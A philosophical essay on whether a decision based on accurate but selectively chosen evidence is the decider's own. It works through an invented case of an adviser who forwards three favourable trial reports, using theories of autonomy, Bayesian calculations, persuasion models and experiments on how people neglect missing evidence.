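# Whether a Decision Made on Truthful but Selected Evidence Is the Decider's Own

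## The question and a case to test it on

People with the formal power to approve or refuse something rarely collect the evidence themselves. A minister reads a briefing and a board reads a summary, but someone else decided what to include. An adviser can say nothing false and still select the facts most likely to produce a particular decision. It is harder to say what went wrong in this case than when a briefing contains lies. Whether the decision then belongs to the person who signed it is a question in the philosophy of autonomy, and the answer affects who takes the blame and whether anyone else has to accept the result. The same question arises when an official approves something on evidence selected by an AI system.

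In an invented case, the head of a public agency must approve or refuse a new product, and she will approve it only if she is at least 70% confident that it works. A laboratory has run ten trials, and five were favourable and five were not. Her adviser has all ten reports and sends her three of the favourable ones. Each report is accurate. She reads the three carefully, assumes they are representative, becomes more than 70% confident, and approves the product. She would have refused if she had seen all ten.

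The decider is the person with the formal right to approve or refuse, in this case the agency head. The adviser is whoever chooses which evidence she sees. The full record is all the relevant evidence the adviser has, which here is the ten reports. The three reports she received are selected evidence if he chose them for the effect he expected them to have on her decision. The selection rule is his policy for choosing, whether or not he tells her about it.

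Her evidence was true, and she reasoned soundly from it. Nobody threatened her, and she applied her own standard. Yet the adviser could have got her to refuse that same day by sending three unfavourable reports instead, which would also have been true.

### Lying, paltering, withholding and selecting

No definition of lying is universally accepted. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional one as making a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner lies when he tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, because he thinks the man is somewhere else, even though the comrade turns out to be there. The adviser in the case would have lied by writing "no trial went badly", but made no such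 statement.

Paltering is the use of true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a recruiter who has interviewed a shortlist and found only one person, Claire, fit for the job. He wants her to think he has alternatives, so he misleads her by saying, truthfully, that more than a hundred people sent in résumés. If he said that five qualified candidates could fill the post, he would be lying. Paltering seems to be common, at least among negotiators. The researchers surveyed 65 executives on a negotiation course. About two thirds said they paltered in most or some of their negotiations, and 80% thought of themselves as honest when they did it.

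Withholding means not passing on something true. The same recruiter withholds if Claire asks about the other candidates and he changes the subject. Rogers and colleagues call this a lie of omission, although the traditional definition of lying requires a statement and so rules this out. Philosophers disagree about whether withholding deceives, which matters for the agency case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of hiding a section of the newspaper so that somebody does not learn about a distant earthquake. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted this as deception because it stops the reader from gaining a true belief. James Mahon replies that the reader is ignorant, not mistaken, and that keeping people ignorant is different from deceiving them. Joseph Ellin, in a passage reproduced in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts withholding as deception when it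 leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. On Ellin's view, whether the agency head was deceived depends on whether she believes something false because she lacks seven reports.

Selecting is choosing what to pass on with the result in mind. A food label selects when it lists nutrients and leaves out taste, and it may nudge shoppers towards choosing food for health reasons. A textbook chapter on reasoning, LibreTexts' *Telling Only Half the Truth*, therefore seems too quick to associate selecting, which it calls "selective representation", with propagandists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses the food label to raise the worry that accurate information might manipulate merely through the choice of what to include, but no shopper comes away from the label with a false belief. Most paltering works by selection, since the palterer leaves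 out some relevant truths and puts others forward. But an adviser can select without paltering by telling the reader what he is doing.

An adviser may have to leave some reports out of a briefing, because nobody can forward everything, but this does not justify leaving out the five that would have produced a refusal. Defenders of "nudges" (small, non-coercive influences that steer people towards better choices) have made a similar appeal to necessity, arguing that somebody has to frame a choice somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded subway car. He cannot help bumping into people, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival out of the doors to make the rival late for a job interview. The parallel is imperfect, because the example concerns non-rational influences such as framing, whereas true reports are evidence. But in both cases,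 the fact that some influence is unavoidable does not justify every way of exerting it.

### What makes a decision one's own

"Her own decision" can mean several things. A decision is *self-governed* when the decider directs it and nobody else directs it through her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) compares this with politics, where a leader can hold office without real power, as when a president genuinely signs laws but an army dictates which ones. Influencing a decision is not enough to direct it in this way. People do not create their desires and values from nothing, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out, and autonomy requires only the capacity to assess them critically. Others can interfere with that capacity by manipulating a person's deliberation. If something is wrong with the agency head's approval, it is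 probably this kind of interference.

A decision is *attributable* to someone when it expresses her own values and judgement. The approval looks attributable to the agency head even if she did not govern it, because she applied her own 70% threshold and weighed the evidence herself. A more cautious official with a threshold of 95% might have refused on the same three reports, so the approval reveals something about her that the adviser foresaw and relied on.

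She is *answerable* for the decision if others may properly ask her to justify it and blame her or hold her liable for it. Causing an outcome is not enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect, and it is doubtful that he is to blame. Self-government is not enough either, since a person can govern herself while being unable to tell right from wrong. Someone can also be answerable for a result that another person steered, as the agency head would be if she knew that her adviser tended to send only good news and could not be bothered to ask for the rest. Philosophers deal with such cases by "tracing". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes direct responsibility from a derivative kind, where the person fails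 some condition of responsibility when she acts but met it at a suitable earlier time. For the agency head, that was when she could have asked.

*Legitimacy* is a decision's standing to bind other people, or to authorise action that affects them, whether or not the decision is correct. An official whose term expired last week might read all ten reports, reason without error and refuse the product. Her refusal would be her own in every sense above, but it would bind nobody. A serving official's decision usually does bind people even if it is badly mistaken, at least until somebody overturns it.

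Having power over someone's choice is also different from using it. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, describe a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission, which he gives. Nobody interferes with her, but her vote depends on his goodwill. An agency head whose adviser keeps the only copy of the file is in much the same position, even when he sends her everything. Harry Frankfurt's example of Jones and Black applies the same distinction to responsibility. Black is ready to make Jones act in a certain way but never has to, because Jones does it unprompted, and Jones seems responsible for what he does. The agency head is worse placed than Jones because her adviser used his power, and his choice of reports partly explains why she approved.

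### Three families of theory

The theories of self-government most relevant to the case are structural, historical or reasons-responsive. Philosophers developed them largely to deal with brainwashing, addiction and the complete reprogramming of a mind, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few have explored how those extreme cases relate to everyday manipulation. Three laboratory reports are a different kind of case from the ones the theories were mainly designed for, and this may explain some of the awkwardness in applying them.

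On a structural theory, an action is self-governed when the motive behind it fits with the agent's own point of view. In Frankfurt's version, the best known, people have desires about which of their desires should move them. An addict who wishes his craving did not move him fails to govern himself, but one who has no objection to his craving is autonomous even if he could not resist it. It doesn't matter where these attitudes came from or whether the agent is well informed. The agency head wants to approve products that work, wants that desire to move her, and is moved by it. If she later learned about the other seven reports, she would be angry about her evidence, but she would have no reason to disown her motive. So on a structural theory, taken strictly, her decision seems to be self-governed.

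Historical theories, associated with John Christman and Alfred Mele, add that it matters how an attitude came about. Suppose two women have identical values, but one developed hers gradually and the other was indoctrinated in a way that left her unable to question them. Frankfurt's test treats the two alike, while on a historical theory the indoctrinated woman is governed by her teachers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Christman and Mele by their stress on the capacity to reason about one's own motives, and adds that a person can exercise this capacity while holding all kinds of false beliefs about what she has reason to do. A false belief by itself therefore cannot settle the agency case. It may matter more that someone else arranged for the agency head to hold it. Her values formed without such interference and her view of the trials did not, but it is not obvious that a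 theory about the origin of values should extend to beliefs about laboratory results.

On reasons-responsive accounts, an agent governs herself only if her motives, or the processes that produce them, respond to a sufficiently wide range of reasons for and against what she does. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who represent this family of views, offer this as a condition of moral responsibility, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, they also suggest that an agent who fails it does not really govern herself. The agency head would have responded to the unfavourable reports if she had seen them, which supports the view that she governed herself. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a line of thought on which ignorance can itself defeat self-government. If doing one thing amounts to doing another, and someone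 authorises the first in the mistaken belief that it is a way of avoiding the second, there is a sense in which she has not authorised what she does. The agency head authorised the approval of a well-supported product, but the product she approved had failed half its trials. This argument may prove too much, because the same reasoning implies that anyone who makes an honest mistake has failed to govern herself.

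### Four variants of the case

The same three reports can reach the agency head in different ways. The four variants below keep the evidence fixed and change the adviser.

| Variant | What the adviser does | What he wants or believes |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan | Sends three favourable reports and hides the selection | Wants approval, whatever the trials show |
| Announced | Sends the same three, having told her beforehand that he passes on only favourable reports | Wants approval, whatever the trials show |
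| Careless | Sends the same three because he never opened the rest of the folder | Has no view about the product |
| Sincere | Sends the same three and hides the selection | Believes that the product works and that the bad results would mislead her |

In the partisan and sincere variants, where the adviser hides the selection, the agency head usually holds one false belief, which is that the three trials fairly represent the record. An official who trusts her adviser will assume this without thinking about it. A wary official might suspect a selection, or form no opinion about what else the file contains, in which case she would lack information without being mistaken.

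That belief also shows where any deception lies. The sincere adviser thinks the product works, so he does not deceive her about that. But he knows that half the trials went badly, and therefore that the three reports misrepresent the record. He may object that she assumed they were representative without his saying so, but several of the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cover causing someone to *continue* in a false belief. One of them adds that the deceiver must bring about the evidence on which the belief rests. Under that definition, a man who gets his friend to read somebody else's book about vampires in England has not deceived him, but a man who wrote the book for that purpose has. The adviser did not write the trial reports, but he put together the packet, which is her evidence about what the record looks like.

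The careless adviser leaves her with the same false belief, but without planning to. Strictly speaking, he has not selected anything, since he chose nothing for its effect. Many philosophers reserve "deceive" for intentional cases and use "mislead" for both intentional and unintentional ones, so in their terms he misled her but did not deceive her. Comparing him with the partisan adviser therefore helps show whether, on a given theory, the problem is the gap in her evidence or the person who made it. In the announced variant, she does not form the false belief, because she knows the selection rule and can discount the reports accordingly or demand the rest of the file.

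Anyone judging such a decision should start by asking whether the selection changed it. If the agency head would have approved after reading all ten reports, the adviser didn't change the outcome, although he may still have treated her badly. If he did change it, the next question is whether he bypassed her capacity to weigh reasons or worked through it. Whether he hid the selection is a separate question, because concealment might wrong her even if her reasoning was intact. The next step is to ask whether she still governed the choice, and only then who is responsible for it, because even if the adviser governed it, she may have had a duty to ask for the file. The last question is whether the approval has authority, which depends on the rules of her office as well as on how she decided, and which concerns members of the public who never saw any of the reports.

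## Working out what the selection changed

Finding out what a selection changed requires comparing the actual decision with hypothetical ones. For the agency head, three comparisons are useful: what she would have decided if she had seen the full record, if she had seen the same three reports but known the selection rule, and if her adviser had held the same file but wanted the opposite result. The case is simple enough that, with some numbers added, each of these can be worked out exactly.

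Suppose that before reading anything she thinks the product is as likely to work as not. Each trial has a 60% chance of a favourable result if the product works and a 40% chance if it does not. The trials are independent, and she knows these rates. She revises her confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. She starts from even odds, multiplies them by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4) for every favourable trial, and divides them by 1.5 for every unfavourable one.

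### The same three reports under different rules

If she takes the three favourable reports at face value, the odds rise to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 3.375 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. She approves because this is above her 70% standard. Two reports would have left her at 69%, so the adviser needed at least three to get her approval.

On the full record, the five favourable and five unfavourable trials cancel out, which leaves her estimate at 50%, and she refuses. One line telling her that five of the ten trials went well would have had the same effect as reading all ten reports, so the adviser can't use the length of the file as an excuse for the selection.

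Now suppose he had announced that he shows three favourable trials whenever he has them. From the three reports, she can then infer only that the record contains at least three favourable trials. Ten trials of a working product include at least three favourable ones 98.8% of the time, and ten trials of a product that does not work include them 83.3% of the time. Dividing 98.8 by 83.3 gives odds of about 1.19 to 1 that the product works, or a probability of about 54%, so she refuses even though the reports are the same.

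An adviser with the opposite aim would have sent three of the unfavourable reports. Taking these at face value, she would put the product at 23% and again refuse.

Her 77% would be correct if the three reports had reached her by chance, for instance because a careless adviser took them from the top of a shuffled folder. Her reasoning was sound, but she was wrong about how the reports had been chosen.

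Yudkowsky (2007) made the general point in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a very similar example. A coin is biased two to one towards either heads or tails. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. The listener should update on the fact that a speaker with a particular policy said this, rather than on the three heads alone. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens a door the contestant did not pick and reveals an empty room. Switching is a good idea if the host always opens an empty room, pointless if he always opens door two whatever is behind it, and a mistake if he opens a door only when the contestant has already found the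 money.

Yudkowsky added in a comment under the essay that a listener's confidence should rise while a one-sided arguer keeps producing points and drop sharply when he stops. In the agency case, suppose the adviser has announced that he will send every favourable report, one at a time, and nothing else. Her confidence rises to 54% at the third report, 60% at the fourth and 69% at the fifth, then falls to 50% when no sixth arrives.

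Selected evidence can even count against the side it favours. A note on Gwern.net, *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, makes this argument about people who offer anything less than the best evidence for their view. If the agency head knows that her adviser sends three favourable reports whenever he can, and he sends two, she should conclude that the other eight trials went badly. The two favourable reports then lower her estimate from 50% to 8%.

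The selection does not justify discarding the reports, because three favourable reports under the announced rule still leave her slightly more confident than before. Yudkowsky also warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore whatever one dislikes.

### How often the adviser gets his way

A single file is a poor measure of the adviser's influence. If eight of the ten trials had been favourable, she would have approved on the full record too, so his selection would have changed nothing. A more informative measure is how often she approves across all the records that ten trials could produce, weighting each record by its probability.

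If she sees the full record, she needs seven favourable trials to approve, since six leave her at 69%. If the adviser selects the trials without her knowing, he needs only three favourable ones to get her approval. An adviser who wants her to refuse can send nothing, even if all ten trials went well, because that leaves her at 50% and she refuses at that level.

| How the evidence reaches her | Approval rate | If the product works | If it does not |
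|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 22% | 38% | 5% |
| Three reports at random | 14% | 22% | 6% |
| Hidden selection for approval | 91% | 99% | 83% |
| The same rule, announced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden selection for refusal | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Changing what the adviser wants moves the approval rate from 91% to 0%, while changing the product's quality moves it only from 99% to 83%. These figures also bear on who or what was the source of the decision (see "Whether the decider still governed the choice").

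The careless adviser and the partisan one send the same three reports and get the same approval on the day of the decision, but their methods differ in how often they lead to approval. If the careless adviser picks reports at random, the decider approves only 14% of the time, and only 6% of the time when the product does not work. The damage he did that day was therefore bad luck, whereas the partisan's method would have produced an approval from nearly any file. The sincere adviser falls in between, depending on how many bad results would change his mind. If he would send the three reports only when at least half the trials were favourable, she would approve 60% of the time.

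Hidden selection does her more harm than having no evidence at all. Only 54% of the products she approves under it work, well short of the 70% she requires, so by her own standard she would have done better to refuse every product without reading anything. When she sees the full record, 87% of the products she approves work, but she also turns down 62% of the products that work. The adviser's selection would have reversed nearly all of those refusals, so showing that he changed a decision does not show that he made it worse.

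A stricter standard gives her some protection. If she demands 80% confidence, the adviser has to find four reports instead of three, and her approval rate falls to about 78%. Her decisions on the full record don't change, because seven favourable trials already give her 84% confidence. If she demands 90%, he needs six reports, and she approves 40% of the time, compared with 9% on the full record.

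But a longer file helps him. If he had twenty trials to choose from and she kept her original standard, he would have three favourable ones more than 99% of the time even if the product did not work. The extra trials would have made her more accurate if she had seen them all.

The exact rates depend on numbers chosen for the example. Six favourable trials fall just short of her standard, so if she had asked for 69% rather than 70%, approval on the full record would have been 40% instead of 22%. The gap between that rate and the rate under hidden selection would still have been large.

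### A judge who knows the rule

An adviser can influence a decider even after announcing his selection rule. In the table, announcing the rule took approval from 91% to 0%, but that rule was clumsy. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed how much a better rule can influence a decider who knows exactly what the adviser is doing.

"Bayesian Persuasion" uses the example of a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation, deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witnesses. The law requires him to report the full outcome, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

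Without any evidence, the judge acquits everybody, because innocence is more likely than guilt. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of the time. The prosecutor can raise that to 60%.

Suppose that 30 of a hundred defendants are guilty and 70 are innocent. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. His best investigation therefore incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, which is 3/7 of the 70. If it incriminated any more innocent people, the judge would stop convicting on its results. She convicts 60 of the hundred defendants, half of them wrongly, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that he designed the investigation to get convictions.

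Kamenica and Gentzkow reach the same answer through the judge's beliefs. Bayes' rule requires only that her possible later beliefs, weighted by their probability, average out to her initial belief. The prosecutor needs her to be 50% sure of guilt for a conviction, and making her any surer doesn't help him. When he can't get a conviction, he loses nothing by letting her be certain of innocence. A 60% chance that she is 50% sure of guilt and a 40% chance that she is certain of innocence average out to her initial 30% belief in guilt.

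The judge gets 70 out of 100 cases right, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would also have got 70 right if she had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everybody. His evidence doesn't improve her accuracy because it never makes guilt more likely than innocence. When she convicts, the two are equally likely, and when she acquits, she does what she would have done without the evidence.

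The result depends on several assumptions. The prosecutor commits to a design and cannot distort or hide what it finds. The judge knows the design, reasons perfectly, and convicts when the two verdicts look equally good. Both share the same starting belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow give practical examples that make the commitment more plausible: American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anybody, and a school can adopt a grading policy too coarse to tell its better students apart. They also prove that the outcome can stay the same even if the prosecutor is free to conceal results, provided that the judge can verify whatever he does send and knows which investigation he ran.

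The agency head is exposed to the same technique. According to Kamenica and Gentzkow, an adviser gains from persuasion when the decider would not otherwise do what he wants and when small changes in her confidence would not change what she does. Both conditions hold for the agency head, as they do for many officials who can only approve or refuse. Suppose her adviser announces that he will always recommend approval when six or more trials were favourable, and that when exactly five were, he will draw lots so that he recommends it nine times in ten. He keeps to this rule, and she sees only his recommendation. A recommendation to approve raises her confidence to just over 70%, which is enough for her to approve, and this happens 58% of the time. Under this rule she would usually approve on the five-five record from the original case too, this time with full knowledge of how the recommendation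 was made.

If he announces his selection rule, her beliefs must average out to 50%, where she started. She approves only at 70% or above, so no announced rule can get her approval more than 50/70, or about 71%, of the time. Hidden selection got it 91% of the time, which was possible only because her beliefs averaged more than 50%. Her confidence was therefore too high in general, not just in one unlucky case. Kamenica (2019) restricts the theory to deciders who understand how the information came about, so it does not cover hidden selection.

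The figures measure how far the outcome depends on the adviser, but that alone can't show whether a decision is the decider's own. The prosecutor doubles the conviction rate without deceiving the judge about anything. She knows what he is doing and has no better verdict on the evidence she has. It would be odd to say that her verdicts belong to him merely because he affects them so much. Somebody could also take control of a decision without changing any rate, by hiding reports from a decider who would have approved anyway. To judge whether a decision is the decider's own, we also need a theory of self-government that specifies which kinds of dependence matter.

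### A decider who assumes the worst

Economists had reached an apparently opposite result thirty years earlier. In 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed a party who, as Kamenica and Gentzkow describe it, must tell the truth but may leave some of it out. Both concluded that this party ends up revealing everything if the other side is sceptical enough.

In the agency case, an adviser whose ten trials were all favourable gains nothing by holding one back, and might make her suspicious, so he sends all ten. If an adviser sends only nine, she can therefore infer that the tenth was unfavourable. An adviser with nine favourable trials then has no reason to send only eight, because she would assume only eight were favourable. The same reasoning continues down to the worst file, so she ends up treating every missing report as a bad one. Economists call this "unravelling".

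The partisan adviser's method fails against a decider like this. She treats three favourable reports as three out of ten, which puts the product at 16%. He does better by sending all five, but that raises her estimate only to 50%. She approves when he can send seven or more and refuses otherwise, as she would have done on the full record.

For this to work, she has to know that ten trials took place, that the adviser has all the reports, that he cannot forge one, that sending them is no burden to him and that he wants approval. He also has to know that she is sceptical. If she does not know how many trials the laboratory ran, a gap in the file might be innocent. Scepticism can also mislead her when the adviser was merely careless. If he sent her three reports at random, the right answer is 77%, but she would arrive at 16% by treating him as a partisan.

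The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of control. Grossman and Milgrom's adviser decides what to reveal from an existing file, while the prosecutor decides which evidence will exist. A sceptical agency head can force someone to disclose a report they are withholding, but not the result of a trial that nobody ran. An adviser who expects scepticism would do better to influence which trials the laboratory runs.

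Another remedy is to hear from a second adviser who wants the opposite outcome. He would send her the five unfavourable reports, and the two packets together would take her to 50%. In the essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky says courts rely on this idea, because one side or the other has a motive to present each piece of evidence. He thinks two such arguers are almost as good as one honest inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but less reliable on problems with many sides. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosing evidence is costly, each party may reveal less because others are revealing things too, and under some conditions the decider ends up worse off with more advisers.

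### Whether people allow for missing evidence

The sceptical decider and the prosecutor's judge reason perfectly about evidence they have not seen. Several experiments have tested whether real people do, and the results mostly suggest that they don't.

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave 137 students summaries of six legal disputes. Some read the arguments for both sides. Others read the background and one side's arguments for some of the cases, and the researchers repeatedly told them that the jurors had read more than this. All the students then estimated how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. The average estimate was 12.3 among those who had read only the plaintiff's arguments, 9.5 among those who had read only the defendant's, and 11.3 among those who had read both. The arguments added no facts to the background material,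 so a student who read one side could have worked out roughly what the other would say.

The one-sided readers were also more confident. The ranges they were 90% sure contained the true number were about 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for people who had read both sides. They should have been less confident, since they hadn't read the other side's arguments. Neither one-sided group predicted more accurately than the people who had read both sides, and the plaintiff-only readers predicted less accurately. In a further experiment, 203 students watched actors deliver longer arguments on video, and the estimates moved further apart, to 12.6 for the plaintiff's side alone and 7.7 for the defendant's. The bias was largest in disputes where both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments. If that carries over to other kinds of evidence, a record split five to five is close to the worst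 case for the agency head.

A simple question reduced the effect of reading only one side. In the last experiment, half of 149 students first rated whether the missing side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between plaintiff-only and defendant-only estimates was 7.1 votes without this question and 2.7 with it. On average, the students expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker, so before being asked they seem to have had no opinion of the other side rather than a low one.

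These students had to imagine what a lawyer might argue, which is hard to do precisely. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, removed that difficulty by telling participants exactly how their evidence was selected. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed and, if there were fewer than three, added others at random to make three. Participants had to pass a test on this rule before they could begin. Somebody who had guessed "above" could work out that any hidden number was 50, 70 or 90, and count it as 70, the average of those three.

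In one round, participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, with two numbers hidden. The visible numbers average 130, but the correct estimate is 110. In a control group of 38 people, who saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, the median answer was 110. Among the 74 who had to infer the hidden numbers, it was 120. Enke put every answer on a scale from 0, for correct reasoning, to 1, for ignoring the hidden numbers completely. Selection raised answers on this scale by 0.4 to 0.6.

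The averages combine two kinds of people. Across the three versions of the experiment that Enke pooled, 60% of participants most often either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them. Few consistently corrected by half. The arithmetic was not too hard, since almost 80% could give the correct average for numbers on one side of 100 when Enke asked them directly. Most of those who went wrong had apparently not thought about the hidden numbers at all. A hint to pay attention to them reduced the median score from 0.5 to 0.1 and the mean from 0.5 to 0.3. People also neglected the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were harder to average, even though correcting for the hidden ones was no more difficult. Officials with long briefings to read may therefore be more likely to overlook what was left out.

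Enke repeated the main treatment with 75 new participants and again found a score of 0.5, and an earlier set of experiments with a similar design also found neglect. The same researcher ran all of these experiments, so they are weaker confirmation than an independent replication would be. But Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found a similar failure in a game much closer to the one that Grossman and Milgrom analysed. One player had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. Players with good news disclosed it and those with bad news tended to keep quiet, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. The players who withheld information had, on average, accurate expectations of how receivers would react, so they expected less scepticism than unravelling requires.

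The evidence is mixed on whether experience helps people allow for selection. Jin and colleagues found that players were not sceptical enough when they did not receive repeated feedback. In Enke's experiment, participants who had already completed six rounds and learned the true answers did no better afterwards. An official who approves products may get less feedback than either group, and it may come years later.

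People sometimes draw conclusions from what an advocate failed to produce. In four experiments by McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), participants heard both sides of a dispute, and a case that others had judged to be weak support for one side often made them more confident in the other. That is the correct response if they assumed they were hearing the best case for the first side. But they had a weak argument in front of them to prompt that conclusion, and nothing prompts people to think of a missing report.

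Nobody in these experiments held an office or had to answer for the result, and an experienced official may have learned to ask what is missing. Still, the findings suggest that an adviser who announces his rule may not change the decision. If the agency head corrects for the rule, she ends up at 54% and refuses. If she understands the rule but still averages only the results in front of her, as many of Enke's participants did, she ends up at 77% and approves, as she would have if he had said nothing. Asking her, before she decides, to estimate how the other seven trials went might do more good than the announcement.

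## Whether selected truths go around the decider's reason

In 1974 Lawrence Stern described manipulation as bypassing or subverting another person's rational or moral capacities to get some result. Cohen (2025) writes in *An Elusive Concept* that this still seems to be the most popular account of what is distinctive about manipulation. The account fits hypnosis and brainwashing well, but it fits the agency head's case less obviously. She read three accurate reports, assumed they were representative, and drew the right conclusion given that assumption. If her adviser manipulated her, he did it by giving her evidence to reason from.

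"Bypassing" has another meaning in debates about free will. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, uses it for cases where someone acquires values or desires, for instance through brain surgery, without exercising her capacity to assess and revise them. That meaning doesn't apply here, because the adviser did nothing to the agency head's values.

### Gorin's case against the bypassing view

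Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, reconstructs the argument for the popular view that manipulation is wrong because it either fails to engage the listener's reason or stops it from working properly. The argument is that rational persuasion, which engages the listener's capacity to reason, is morally harmless or even admirable. Since manipulation is wrong, it can't consist of rational persuasion. Gorin rejects the assumption that nobody can use a harmless form of influence manipulatively.

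Daniel Dennett had relied on something close to that assumption in a 2012 essay, *Erasmus: Sometimes a Spin Doctor is Right*, which argued that influence is not manipulative so long as it involves the person's rationality. By that test, the adviser manipulates nobody in any of the four variants, and neither does the prosecutor who designs an investigation to win convictions. Critics replied that many things other people can alter always affect how a person reasons, and therefore which reasons she ends up endorsing. The evidence on the agency head's desk is surely one of them. Dennett's test also does not distinguish the partisan adviser from one who sends all ten reports, since the agency head reasons equally well in both cases.

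Gorin's first example is a sceptical politician who quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives. They take the quotations as a sign that he is like them, and vote for him. He has manipulated them, but his plan would have failed if they could not draw inferences. The adviser also needs a decider who reasons, because selected evidence would not influence an official who decided by tossing a coin.

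If manipulators don't have to bypass reason, perhaps they have to subvert it. One way is to produce a state of mind that interferes with reasoning, as when officials frighten the public before introducing a security bill. But Gorin describes a doctor who exploits a flaw already present in a patient's reasoning, getting her to turn down a treatment merely by telling her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do.

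The agency head's adviser does not frighten or confuse her either, but his method differs from the doctor's. The patient could have worked out the survival rate for herself, so the doctor's method would not have swayed a perfect reasoner. But nobody could work out the other seven results from the three reports, so even a perfect reasoner who trusted the adviser would have ended up at 77%.

Subverting someone's reason might instead mean stopping it from serving its purpose, which is to help them achieve their own ends. This reading fits the agency head much better, because under hidden selection barely half the products she approves work, well short of her own standard.

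In Gorin's counterexample, Jacques is convinced that life without God would be meaningless and not worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself, as his own beliefs implied he should. James has manipulated Jacques without impeding his reasoning.

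James is selecting too, because he looked for arguments on one side. But people can often assess an argument without knowing why someone chose it, and a valid proof is valid no matter who chose it. By contrast, a trial report's value as evidence about a product depends partly on how the report got into the packet. The agency head is therefore in a worse position with one-sided evidence than Jacques is with one-sided arguments, although Jacques may have missed a good reply that James withheld.

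On a still broader view, the function of reason is to guide people towards what they have reason to do, even if they don't know they have that reason. On this view, James subverts Jacques's reason if Jacques in fact had good reason to live. The partisan adviser subverts the agency head's reason because the full record gave her reason to refuse.

Gorin gives two counterexamples to this version. In one, a man plans to tell a woman an enormous lie, and first earns her trust by giving her sound arguments and sensible advice. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In the other, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming, which will not win her the election. She campaigns on policies that poll well, argues for them persuasively, and after winning pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the correct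 ones. In both examples, people do what they have good reason to do, for those reasons, yet someone has manipulated them.

The election example is less convincing than it looks. The candidate argued honestly for some policies but played down the one she cared about because it would have lost her votes. That is selection, so it is not clear that her voters responded well to all their reasons. The example of the undelivered lie is clearer, and a similar case could arise at the agency. Suppose the adviser sends complete files on ten minor products so that the agency head will have stopped checking by the time a product he cares about comes up. If he changes jobs before then, she will have received only complete files. Gorin would say that he manipulated her into trusting him, but it is hard to find anything wrong with her ten decisions.

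Gorin has good grounds for denying that every manipulator subverts reason, but the partisan adviser may still have subverted the agency head's. His selection kept her from achieving her own aim and from doing what the full record gave her reason to do. The case closest to Gorin's examples is one in which eight of ten trials are favourable and the partisan adviser sends her three of the favourable reports. She approves, and the full record supports her decision, but he would have sent the same three reports if the other seven trials had gone badly.

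### Accounts based on what the decider does not know

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects most of the rival definitions of manipulation. Philosophers have tested these definitions mainly on cases such as guilt trips, advertising and nudges, so the verdicts on the agency case are inferences from the definitions' wording. Hugh Breakey devised an account for cases where a persuader leaves out true evidence (see "Whether hiding the selection wrongs the decider").

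Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which is influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. The agency head knows that the reports are influencing her, but she doesn't know that the adviser's selection is influencing her too. By this definition, both the partisan and the sincere adviser manipulate her, unless she could easily have found out about the selection. If she could have learned how many trials there were by calling the laboratory once, neither adviser seems to have manipulated her. This is awkward, because how easily she could have checked seems to have more to do with her diligence than with what they did.

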